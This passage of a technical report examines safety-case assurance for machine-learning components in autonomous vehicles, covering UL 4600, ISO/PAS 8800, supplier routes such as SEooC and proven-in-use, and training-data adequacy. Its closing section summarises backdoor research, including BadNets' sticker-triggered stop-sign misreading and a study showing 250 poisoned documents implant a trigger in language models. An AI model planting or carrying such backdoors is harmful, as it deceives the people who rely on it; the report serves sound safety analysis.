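A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. When a developer claims that a machine-learning component meets its safety requirements, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, calls for arguments about the data and the learning process as well as test results.

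Suppose the robotaxi company claims that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the robotaxi's total risk to remain acceptable. The company might divide this claim as follows.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Gap left by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector performs well enough | Missed and false detections stay within the company's limits throughout the ODD | Both rates on street footage kept out of training, broken down by lighting and type of pedestrian | No information on which rare groups or conditions need extra tests |
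| The training data was adequate | The data covers the people and conditions in the ODD | Records of where and when the company filmed, and checks on its labels | No record of what the web images show |
| The learning process was sound | Engineers justified and checked each training step | Logs of the fine-tuning runs | No account of how the supplier trained the encoder |

Only the first row can do much to make up for the gaps in the other two. For instance, the company could stage extra tests with wheelchair users. If the detector finds them in all 300 independent encounters, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300). That is useful evidence, but a miss rate of 1% could still be far too high for a robotaxi.

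A second sensor would strengthen the argument. If lidar also misses at most one wheelchair user in 100, and the two systems fail independently, both will miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters. It is reasonable to assume independence for some causes of failure, such as poor light, which affects a camera much more than lidar, but not when a parked van hides the person from both. A second camera network built from the same encoder would help much less, because the shared encoder may make both networks miss the same people.

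The company should also state in the safety case that the supplier provided no data records and explain why it considers the other evidence sufficient. An assessor could disagree with that explanation but would know what was missing.

### The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case without showing what a complete one looks like. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a template. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which helped develop UL 4600 and sells services in this field. The template's top-level claim is that the "autonomous driver", meaning the system that drives the vehicle, is safe enough to operate in its ODD. Three groups of arguments support this claim.

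"Live It Right" concerns the organisations that build and operate the vehicle, including their safety culture. "Engineer It Right" is the argument that the company identified the hazards and used rigorous methods to design and test its safeguards. "Operate It Right" is the argument that the company is following its operating restrictions and that problems occur on the road no more often than it predicted. The framework links claims to safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim no longer holds.

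The second and third groups both depend on quantitative fault trees. A fault tree shows which combinations of causes can lead to a hazard, and engineers attach an expected frequency to each cause. In example A, one branch might show a collision happening if the camera detector and the lidar both miss a pedestrian. The company would compare its estimates with results from simulation and road tests, and later with fleet data. If the detector missed more people than expected, the company would have to investigate and could take the fleet off the road.

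A pretrained encoder mainly weakens the "Engineer It Right" arguments. These rely on the work products that safety standards require and on independent assessments of the manufacturer's conformity, and the supplier of a web-trained encoder may have neither. To make up for this, the developer could rely more on operational measures, such as keeping the robotaxi away from school zones and busy city centres. Wagner and Carlan allow such route limits, but they do not accept planned updates to the detector as a reason for setting a low standard at launch. In their framework, the vehicle must meet all its performance indicators before deployment, and data from the road then increases confidence that it meets them.

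For machine-learning components, Wagner and Carlan suggest filling in the lower levels of the template with argument patterns from AMLAS. They also propose "safety case interfaces", which would state the assumptions one safety case makes and the guarantees it offers to another. Their example is a driving system whose safety case has to fit into that of the whole vehicle, but an encoder supplier could use the same idea. The supplier might guarantee a certain accuracy on a published set of images, assuming daylight and a minimum resolution. It could not write a full UL 4600 safety case, because that would have to show safety for a specific application and environment, and a general-purpose encoder has neither.

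### Where the scopes differ

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 differ in scope on AI outside the vehicle and on driving that a person supervises. UL 4600 treats an off-board function that helps to control the vehicle, such as cloud-based route planning, as part of the item, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the vehicle's interactions with it. ISO/PAS 8800 applies whether or not a person is watching the road, but under UL 4600 a company's safety argument cannot rely on the driver's attention.

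This puts example B largely outside UL 4600. If the voice assistant chooses the wrong lane change, the carmaker will probably want to argue that the driver would notice and correct it, and UL 4600 gives no way to assess that argument.

The clause does leave some aspects of supervised driving in scope. In one of its examples, a vehicle is designed to give a human driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. UL 4600 covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is long enough. By the same logic, if the car in example B is meant to display each lane change for three seconds before starting it, the carmaker could use UL 4600 to check that the display works as designed, but would need other guidance to show that drivers read the display and react in time.

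A small change to example B brings the language model fully into scope. Suppose a passenger in a driverless robotaxi says "pull over on the right", and the same online model selects the manoeuvre. Because nobody is supervising and the model helps control the vehicle, the safety case must cover the model, including the possible effects of flaws in its training data. The table shows these differences.

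| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving supervised by a person | In scope | In scope only where the argument does not depend on the supervision |
| AI on an outside server that helps control the vehicle | Interactions in scope, development excluded | Part of the item |
| Example A, the pedestrian detector | In scope | In scope |
| Example B, with a driver | Interactions with the language model in scope | Largely out of scope |
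| Example B, changed to a driverless robotaxi | Interactions with the language model in scope | Language model in scope as part of the item |

For the driverless version, UL 4600 is more demanding than ISO/PAS 8800, but it does not give the robotaxi company any more access to the model. The company would have to argue about the risk from a network that it cannot inspect and that the supplier may change.

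### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 requires two checks of the safety case, first by the development team and then by an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by a member of the voting committee, describes the assessor's job under the first edition as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability. Koopman explains that the second edition expanded the job, so the assessor now has to examine the safety case's technical substance as well as its form.

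The assessor may still work for the same company if the relationship is at arm's length, though Koopman told Mobility Engineering in 2020 that he encourages companies to use an outside firm. The company does not have to publish its safety case, show it to any third party, or announce the result of the assessment. The assessment report states how far the company has met the requirements without revealing the argument or the evidence.

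There are good reasons for this design. When UL wrote the standard, the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it, and a fixed test could have held back better designs. Gatik, an autonomous trucking company, cites this neutrality as one of its reasons for basing its safety case framework on UL 4600, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Confidentiality may also let engineers describe weaknesses more candidly, since they would not be revealing them to competitors. Suppliers of pretrained models may likewise be more willing to share training records that will not become public.

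However, outsiders cannot check the result. The company defines what counts as acceptable risk, writes the argument and can employ the assessor. Koopman and Widen warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret a standard's definitions in whatever way costs least. Wagner and Carlan observe that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk. Some companies publish part of their argument. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has released the first four levels, and Wagner and Carlan have released nine levels of their template. These show which claims a company intends to support, but readers cannot tell whether the claims are true without the evidence.

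An outside assessor would make it harder for a company to approve a weak argument, but would have no more right than the company to see an encoder supplier's records. Confidentiality also limits what companies can learn from each other. If several robotaxi companies fine-tuned the same open-weight encoder and one discovered that it often misses wheelchair users at dusk, that company could record the finding in its safety case and correct its own detector. UL 4600's disclosure rules would not require it to tell the others.

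## Dividing safety work between the model supplier and the vehicle maker

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 give a vehicle maker no right to see a supplier's records. In the car industry, that access normally comes from a contract. Where no suitable contract exists, companies can still accept a component made elsewhere by treating it as a safety element out of context (SEooC), qualifying it as existing software, arguing that it is proven in use, or applying ISO/PAS 8926. Engineers designed these routes for conventional hardware and software, and each is hard to apply to a pretrained model for a different reason.

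### Joint development

In a development interface agreement, a customer and a supplier divide the safety tasks and agree what evidence to exchange. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), the two companies comply with ISO 26262 jointly and agree their responsibilities for every phase from concept to decommissioning. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must evaluate whether the candidate can develop parts of comparable complexity and integrity level. Evidence can include the candidate's past performance and the results of earlier safety assessments. The same rules apply between the supplier and its subcontractors.

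The supplier then delivers the agreed work products, such as requirements, safety analyses and test reports, and the customer reviews them. If a work product is missing or inadequate, the customer can hold the supplier to the agreement. *A Business Model for selling components with safety certificates* (Bergenhem, Skarin and Wenger) describes reviews in joint meetings, where the customer can read the safety case and detailed design documents but not take copies. Suppliers find this uncomfortable because it exposes their trade secrets, but they could lose the sale if they refuse.

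This route would suit the robotaxi company in example A if it had commissioned its encoder. It could have required the supplier to count the wheelchair users in the training images and report the number. But the company downloaded the encoder, and ISO notes that the clause is not relevant to purchases that place no responsibility for safety on the supplier. ISO exempts off-the-shelf software from the clause only if someone has qualified it or developed it as an SEooC.

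### Components built on assumptions

A chipmaker that sells one microcontroller to twenty carmakers cannot agree on the safety requirements with each of them before it starts the design. It can instead develop the chip as a safety element out of context (SEooC), designing it for an assumed set of safety requirements and an assumed type of vehicle. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, sets out the division of work for software.

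The supplier provides a safety case showing that the component meets its assumed requirements, and a safety manual. The manual lists those requirements, the "assumptions of use" that the integrator has to satisfy, and integration instructions. The supplier's evidence is valid only within the assumed environment, so the integrator must check that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that every assumption of use holds in its vehicle. If either check fails, the component is unsuitable unless the integrator adds other safety measures.

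Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012) find in *Safety Element out of Context* that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along a supply chain. For example, if a chip supplier assumes "adequate cooling" in its manual and the chip overheats, the supplier and its customer may disagree about who made the mistake.

### Qualifying existing software

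Clause 12 of the same part of ISO 26262 lets a company reuse an existing software component, such as a mathematics library, that was not developed to the standard. The company specifies what the component must do and tests it against that specification, including how it behaves when something goes wrong. The company needs the component, its documentation and a list of known errors from the supplier. The component does not qualify if it fails to meet the specification or if a known error could violate a safety requirement. The automotive software company ETAS (2026) describes the clause as a route for less complex applications.

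An encoder is a poor candidate for Clause 12 even if its code is short, because nobody can write down what its output, perhaps 1,000 numbers per image, should be for a given street scene. The robotaxi company could specify the finished detector instead, because a test can check whether it correctly reports a person. But Clause 12 is for software that already exists, and the detector is the company's own new product.

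### The proven-in-use argument

A company can also base a safety argument on a component's service history. The component may come from another vehicle, another industry or an off-the-shelf range not intended for cars. Schlummer (2012), a German dissertation based on a 2010 draft of ISO 26262, sets out the conditions for such proven-in-use arguments in the car industry. The company needs a specification of the component, the safety goals that apply to it and field data from its previous use, with at least a year of operation for each unit observed. It must also analyse any changes to the component or its surroundings.

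An incident counts against the candidate if the candidate caused it and it could have violated a safety goal, even if no one was hurt. At ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, the company must show a rate below one incident in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same limit. The draft sets the confidence level at 70%. At a true rate of λ, the probability of no incident in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.3, for 70% confidence, gives T ≈ 1.2/λ, or about 1.2 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would need 24 years. The draft allows a provisional limit three times as high while no incident has occurred, which shortens this to eight years.

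An encoder's downloads don't count toward that total, because most of its users have no safety goals that would let them recognise an incident, and they probably don't log operating hours.

Fine-tuning also makes it hard to rely on the software's history. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software must remain identical for its history to count, which rules out retraining. Schlummer's account is slightly more permissive, since a company may keep the history if it shows that a change does not affect the safety of the whole system. However, fine-tuning is meant to change how the network responds to pedestrians, so the robotaxi company could hardly claim that it has no effect on safety.

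### ISO/PAS 8926

Operating systems such as Linux are too complex for Clause 12, and their developers did not follow ISO 26262. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*, for such software. ETAS calls it a bridge for complex software and expects the third edition of ISO 26262 to include its content.

Under ISO's 2023 draft of the document, the company classifies the software by how uncertain its development history is and how complex it is. Errors are more likely if nobody knows how the developers worked, and complexity makes them harder to find. The classification determines whether Clause 12 is enough or the company has to do more, such as evaluating the software's suitability and adding external mechanisms to detect its failures. The company can also set a complexity limit, beyond which the software becomes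 unmanageable and the draft does not recommend using it.

This route demands the least from the supplier. The draft lists the supplier's development rules and processes as information the company "can" consider, not as a prerequisite. That looks promising for an open-weight encoder, but it is unclear how to rate the encoder's complexity. The draft mentions measures such as lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. The code that runs a neural network is short and has few branches, so the encoder would rate as simple on both measures. Yet the draft defines complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify, and by that definition a network with hundreds of millions of weights is extremely complex. The definition is the better guide, and under it the encoder could exceed a company's complexity limit.

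The table compares the routes.

| Route | What the supplier provides | What the integrator checks | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development interface agreement | The agreed requirements, analyses and test reports | The supplier's capability, then each work product | A missing or inadequate work product, or an unmet requirement |
| SEooC | Assumed requirements, assumptions of use, a safety case and a safety manual | Every assumption against the actual vehicle | A false assumption that no added measure makes up for |
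| Software qualification (Clause 12) | The component, its documentation and its known errors | Behaviour against a written specification | A failed test, or a known error that could violate a safety requirement |
| Proven in use | An unchanged product and reliable field data | Changes, hours of operation and incidents | An incident rate above the limit for the integrity level |
| ISO/PAS 8926 | The software and any records of its origin | Development history, complexity, suitability and failure modes | Software that is unsuitable or too complex to manage |

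### Taking the encoder through the SEooC route

SEooC fits a general-purpose encoder most naturally, because the encoder's supplier does not know the final product. Suppose the supplier in example A decided to sell a version for cars.

The encoder's supplier would first assume a use, for instance a forward-facing camera on a car that drives in towns at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting. It would then assume a safety requirement, which might be that the encoder and a detection layer together find 99% of people who appear at least 60 pixels tall in the image. The supplier would have to specify a standard detection layer for this, because the encoder produces numbers rather than detections.

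The evidence would include test results and records of the training images, broken down by lighting and type of pedestrian. The safety manual would identify the exact version of the weights, the image format and the known weaknesses, and state whether the buyer may fine-tune the encoder. Bergenhem and colleagues list what such manuals contain for conventional software under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. The list includes unresolved errors, the knowledge expected of the integrator and how the integrator can request changes.

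The robotaxi company would then check each assumption, and some checks require calculation. Suppose an object's height in pixels in the company's camera is 1,000 times its real height divided by its distance. An adult 1.7 metres tall reaches 60 pixels at about 28 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall only at about 18 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. The assumed requirement is therefore adequate for the adult but not for the child, because the car could be too close to stop by the time the supplier's evidence applies.

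The company could reject the encoder or add a safety measure. Slowing to 40 km/h would cut the stopping distance to about 16 metres. A camera with a longer focal length would make the child reach 60 pixels sooner, but it would narrow the view. The company could find the problem on paper because the supplier had stated its requirement precisely.

Even this cooperative supplier would struggle to cover every use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric motor for cars that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. In their experience, analysing every combination is more complex than analysing one actual design. A vision encoder has far more possible uses, so its supplier would have to keep the assumed use narrow. Bergenhem and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that suppliers often have particular customers in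 mind and make assumptions that fit nobody else.

Unused functions are another difficulty. A conventional SEooC often includes functions that the buyer does not need, and ZVEI describes how to keep them inactive, for example by having the compiler remove unused code or by monitoring which functions the program calls. A web-trained encoder also responds to cartoons, advertisements and product logos. These responses use the same weights as its response to pedestrians, so the robotaxi company cannot switch them off. It could only test whether they cause trouble, for instance with a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus.

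The process stops almost immediately with the open-weight encoder that the robotaxi company actually downloaded, because the release includes no assumed safety requirement for the company to compare with its own. The company could write assumptions on the supplier's behalf, but these would be the company's own specification, with no evidence from the supplier to support them. If the company found an unexpected weakness at dusk, it could ask about it in a public forum, but nobody would be obliged to answer.

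Open-source software raises similar problems. In slides on its use in safety-critical systems, Ahmann (2026) notes that there is no traditional supplier management, that the developers are harder to direct, and that it is unclear whether a community can be liable, though a commercial provider may be. A company could similarly test an open-weight encoder for driving, write a safety manual and sell support, which would give integrators someone to hold responsible. However, that company may know no more about the training images than its customers do, whereas a company that supports open-source software can read all the source code.

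### Upstream and downstream assurance

The missing safety requirement reflects a difference in what the two sides normally assess. Developers of general-purpose models evaluate what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, largely apart from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues call this upstream safety. They call traditional safety engineering downstream safety, because engineers start from a hazard in a specific setting and trace the failures that could cause it. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, but in a factory the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance.

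Upstream and downstream results are hard to combine. McDermid and colleagues observe that downstream targets may be one unsafe failure in a million hours or fewer, while attempts to bypass a model's safeguards in upstream tests have success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use, which the upstream tests largely leave out. McDermid and colleagues consider these evaluations conceptually similar to analyzing an SEooC, since both examine a component before anyone knows its final setting. The similarity is limited because a benchmark score usually comes without the kind of assumptions that an integrator can check for an SEooC.

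Feakins and colleagues describe assuring a model both upstream and downstream as a dual challenge for the integrator. Some measures that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for keeping a system's behaviour in line with human intent are difficult for an integrator to carry out. For example, Feakins and colleagues classify reward modelling, which trains a model with feedback on its outputs, as expensive and generally upstream. An integrator can more easily write instructions for the model, but they regard this as untested for safety-critical use without tests in context. They conclude that measures around the model, such as monitoring and careful selection, become more important, and they leave open what suppliers should owe integrators.

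McDermid and colleagues propose that suppliers pass on information about how their models fail. Engineers already look for hazards with guide words such as "omission", "commission" and "other than". For the detector in example A, an omission would be missing a pedestrian, a commission would be detecting a person who isn't there, and an "other than" error might be mistaking a wheelchair user for a cyclist. The supplier could state which kinds of image make each error more likely, and the integrator would work out whether such images occur on the roads where the vehicle will drive. In the paper's example, the integrator asks whether a change from French to German road signs could lead a self-driving vehicle onto an unsafe path.

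This division of labour is sensible because each side contributes what it is best placed to know. But it is still a research proposal, and McDermid and colleagues call their failure categories speculative, partly because a general-purpose model has no narrow specification to deviate from.

### Arguing safety from behaviour in the vehicle

An integrator might reply that it doesn't need assurance from the model supplier, because the vehicle's behaviour harms people whatever records the supplier kept, and the integrator can observe that behaviour under realistic conditions. ISO/PAS 8926 partly supports this by treating information about the supplier's process as optional. McDermid and colleagues also insist that engineers can judge risk only in the context of use.

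The reply works for less strict failure-rate targets but not for the target for fatal failures. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, calculate that a company needs about 60,000 hours of driving without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in 20,000 hours. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 5,000 hours a year, could cover that in about six weeks. Their target for fatal failures is one in 10 million to 100 million hours, which would take the same fleet 60 to 600 years to demonstrate. They turn to simulation for the remaining evidence, which requires showing that the simulation is realistic.

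Even the six-week test is valid only if the driving matches what customers will encounter and the model stays the same. Motorway driving gives little evidence of how the model handles junctions, and in example B the supplier of the online language model might replace it halfway through. More generally, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reports wide agreement that the development process is the most important factor in software quality and that testing afterwards is not sufficient. That view comes from conventional software, where engineers can inspect the process and the code, but it applies at least as strongly to a network they cannot read.

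The integrator can improve its position by designing the vehicle to rely less on the model. If a second, independent system catches most missed pedestrians, the detector might need to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, which the test fleet could demonstrate in about three weeks. This is probably the best use of the argument from behaviour. But it depends on the two systems failing independently, and McDermid and colleagues warn that different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If the robotaxi company added a second camera network from another supplier, it would want to know whether both suppliers had used the same web images. Road tests could reveal common shared failures, but rare ones might not appear for years, so even an argument from behaviour may need information that only the suppliers have.

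### What suppliers provide in 2026

Most suppliers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The card may warn against the use an integrator has in mind. OpenAI's card for CLIP (2021), a widely used model whose vision encoder was trained on captioned web images, lists any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, so a robotaxi company could lawfully build it into its detector. But the company would have to explain in its safety case why it disregarded OpenAI's advice.

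Licences can also exclude driving. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.1 language models (2024) prohibits uses that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including the operation of "transportation technologies". A carmaker that put Llama 3.1 in charge of lane changes would probably breach the policy, even with a good safety case. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 contain no such exclusion, but they provide the software "as is", without a warranty. Models built for driving can be restricted too. NVIDIA released the weights of one, Alpamayo 1, under a non-commercial licence. An integrator therefore has to check the terms of the exact version it plans to use.

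Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that integrate them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The minimum does not include failure rates or safety requirements, and providers may protect their trade secrets.

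This duty would help the carmaker in example B, whose closed language model is a typical general-purpose model. It would probably not help the robotaxi company in example A, because the Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from the duty unless they pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and an encoder that only converts images into numbers can do neither.

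Feakins and colleagues also ask whether integrators will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems without access to a model's internal workings. For cars, the Act as adopted leaves this largely to type approval, the process by which authorities allow a vehicle model onto the market.

The table sets these documents against what an integrator needs.

| What the integrator needs | Typical open-weight release | Closed general-purpose model under EU law |
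|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the model in a vehicle | Depends on the licence, which may exclude transport | Depends on the contract and the acceptable use policy |
| A safety requirement, with evidence that the model meets it | Benchmark scores | A description of capabilities, with no required failure rates |
| Records of who and what the training data shows | A general description, if any | The type and origin of the data and how the provider curated it |
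| Failure modes and the inputs that cause them | General limitations | General limitations |
| A model that does not change | Yes, once the integrator has saved a copy | Only if the contract guarantees it |
| Someone obliged to answer questions | Usually nobody | Depends on the contract |

The open-weight release is more stable, while the closed model may come with better documentation and a party to hold responsible. Neither comes with the safety requirement that a safety element out of context (SEooC) starts from. A large carmaker could try to negotiate for one, but a model supplier with millions of other customers has little reason to accept responsibility for a car.

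### What a certificate covers

Bergenhem and colleagues suggest that third-party certificates could reconcile a supplier's secrecy with a customer's need for evidence. An accredited assessor would examine the complete safety case, including the trade secrets, and the customer would receive only a certificate and the safety manual. For a pretrained model, the assessor could study the training records without the supplier publishing them. The idea depends on trust, and Bergenhem and colleagues concede that carmakers may still want to see the underlying evidence. It also depends on what the assessor examined, as NVIDIA's Halos safety programme for autonomous vehicles and robots illustrates.

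Topan and colleagues report that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland used ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to assess the safety management planning and the verification and validation strategy for NVIDIA's level 4 driving system. This is evidence that NVIDIA has a sound plan, but an integrator still needs to know whether NVIDIA followed it and what the tests found.

Suppliers typically develop microcontrollers as safety elements out of context (SEooCs), according to ZVEI. A chip's functional safety certificate concerns hardware faults and errors in the chip's design. It can support a claim that the processor will run the detector's calculations correctly, but a chip without faults can still run a detector that misses wheelchair users. The integrator has to follow the chip's safety manual and show separately that the detector is good enough.

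Software products from suppliers include NVIDIA's DriveOS and BlackBerry's QNX OS for Safety. TÜV Rheinland has certified the QNX product to ASIL D. An operating system's certificate can support the argument that one program will not corrupt another's memory or take its processor time, which matters if an entertainment app runs on the same computer as the detector. The integrator remains responsible for configuring the system as the manual requires and for everything that runs on it.

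Certification is least developed for trained models. NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory for companies that use its platform. The laboratory's accreditation from ANAB, the American accreditation board, covers inspections against ISO/PAS 8800 (*Scope of Accreditation*, 2025). The listed method is a review of documentation, so an inspector may confirm that the required records exist and are consistent without running the model. *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), from the American standards institute ANSI, describes these evaluations as a foundation for future certification. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* makes a similarly limited claim, presenting the laboratory's reports and certificates as supporting evidence for the approval of the final system.

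Buyers may also question the laboratory's independence, since its owner sells the platform that the inspected products run on. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, partly addresses this concern by requiring impartiality. A carmaker that still has doubts could hire its own assessor, but the assessor would need the supplier's permission to see the same records.

Even a rigorous certificate for a model would apply only to a particular version and an assumed use. Bergenhem and colleagues maintain that nobody can finally judge an SEooC safe outside its vehicle, and they expect changes for individual customers to require recertification. In example A, the robotaxi company changes the encoder by fine-tuning it. A supplier could plan for this by stating in the safety manual which layers the buyer may retrain, on what kind of data, and which tests the buyer must then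 repeat. The certificate could then cover the original encoder and that procedure. The robotaxi company would have to show that it followed the procedure and that the resulting detector works on the streets where it operates.

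## Training data the vehicle maker cannot inspect

A supplier can document a model's training data only as far as it knows what the data contains. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires more than a description. As Hawkins summarises it, a company must look for inadequacies in its datasets, find their causes, work out whether they could violate a safety requirement on the AI, and specify countermeasures. The robotaxi company in example A can do this for its own street footage but not for the web images used to train its encoder, and the encoder's supplier could do only part of it for those images.

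### A dataset built for the job

ISO divides the dataset lifecycle into safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), another Qualcomm paper, illustrates the lifecycle with its own example requirements. Suppose the robotaxi company follows this lifecycle to build a set of pedestrian images.

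The safety analysis lists ways the dataset could cause a missed pedestrian. Engineers can apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data, which might reveal that it has no pedestrians at night. They can also work backwards from a missed pedestrian to possible causes in the data. They repeat the analysis on the requirements, the design and the finished images.

The next product is a specification that links each dataset requirement to a safety requirement on the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties to consider, including completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence. Independence means that information does not leak between datasets, as it would if successive frames of one video were split between the training and test sets. One of the paper's example requirements is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Another is that no labelled pedestrian may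 be more than 70% hidden. That limit may keep the labels reliable, but a child stepping out from behind a parked van is more than 70% hidden at first, so the company would need another requirement for such cases.

In the design step, the company plans where and when to film, which scenes to simulate, what to record about each image and how to separate the training and test data. In the implementation step, it produces the labelled images.

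Verification then checks the images against the written requirements. In the paper's example, a set of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 have annotations. Validation checks whether the dataset suits its intended use. A set of 10,000 fully annotated images would pass verification against the first requirement, but would fail validation for a robotaxi that drives at night if every image showed daylight. Maintenance continues after launch, for instance when the company expands to a city where many people ride electric scooters.

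Even a purpose-built dataset is unlikely to be complete. Hawkins wants images of road signs in every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. His categories give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each of the 43 sign types must appear in every combination. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Many combinations will not occur in practice, but somebody has to decide which ones. O'Brien recommends identifying the factors that most affect the model's behaviour and checking that the training and test sets cover their full range.

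Data collected for another purpose can also go through this process. Hawkins's images come from German roads, although the vehicle will drive in the UK. Because the developers had the images, they were able to check that the original camera was comparable with the vehicle's and remove signs not found on UK roads from the dataset.

### The same steps for web images

The encoder's supplier collected the training images before the robotaxi company had specified a detector, so the lifecycle begins in the wrong order. The table shows how much of the lifecycle each party could complete, assuming the supplier cooperates and has kept its data.

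| Activity | Supplier | Integrator | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Can look for general gaps, such as a shortage of night scenes | Can say which gaps would endanger pedestrians | Can analyse the hazards of a vehicle that nobody has designed yet |
| Requirements | Can set general rules on size, resolution and content | Can write requirements for street scenes, but too late to affect the collection | Can link the original collection rules to the detector's safety requirements |
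| Design | Can choose and record sources and filters | Can design only its own fine-tuning data | Can balance the set for every possible use |
| Implementation | Can collect and filter the images | Can add street footage during fine-tuning | Can have people check every image and caption |
| Verification | Can run automated checks and inspect samples | Can repeat the checks if the supplier releases the data | Can rule out a few harmful images among billions |
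| Validation | Can test the encoder on general tasks | Can test the finished detector on its own streets | Can show that the data suits all future products |
| Maintenance | Can correct the data and train a new encoder | Can decide whether to adopt the new encoder, then repeat its tests | Can repair weights already in use by correcting the data |

The two companies could combine what they know in the safety analysis. The robotaxi company could ask how many images show wheelchair users after dark, and the supplier could run an image classifier over the whole set to count them. The classifier's mistakes would distort the count. If it often missed wheelchairs, the shortage would look worse than it is. Checking by hand is impractical because one person looking at a billion images for a second each would need almost 32 years without a break.

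The open-weight encoder in example A comes with no such cooperation, so the robotaxi company can complete only the integrator's column. Whether that is enough depends on how much the pretraining data still affects the encoder after fine-tuning.

### The case for ignoring the pretraining data

To defend the narrower reading of Clause 11, which leaves out the web images, a company could argue that pretraining only sets the starting weights. Other neural networks often start from random weights, and nobody performs a safety analysis of those. Fine-tuning then fits the network to the street footage, and tests show whether the result is good enough.

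Hawkins's stop-sign example gives this view some support. The detector starts from the weights of a truck's network, but the data requirements apply only to three sets of sign images, used for development, internal testing and final verification. Hawkins belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this area, which gives his example some authority, but it is an illustration and doesn't settle how an assessor would interpret the clause.

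In practice, a duty that nobody can fulfil does not make a car safer, and it might lead companies to write pages of speculation about images they have never seen. It would be better for them to use that time to film wheelchair users.

The argument is weakest for rare sights. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights in response to its errors on the examples it receives, so street footage with no wheelchair users cannot produce the errors needed to train the network to recognise them. Unlike random starting weights, pretrained weights already contain many learned associations, which is why developers want them. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) links gaps in training data to failures on the road, such as misinterpreting the aftermath of an accident because the data included too few examples.

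### Faults that survive later training

Ordinary gaps are hard to study because nobody knows exactly where they are. Researchers therefore plant a fault, called a backdoor, that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. They then train the model further on clean data and measure what remains of the fault.

In an early example, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained networks to read US road signs normally but misread signs carrying a particular sticker (the trigger), in one case mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They then retrained the final layers of such a network on clean images of Swedish signs, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The fault persisted, and accuracy dropped by an average of 25% when the trigger was present. This resembles example A with a frozen encoder.

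In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data it takes to plant a fault in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A bigger dataset therefore did not dilute the fault. In a separate experiment with a different fault, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect, at a rate that varied with how the bad data had been mixed in.

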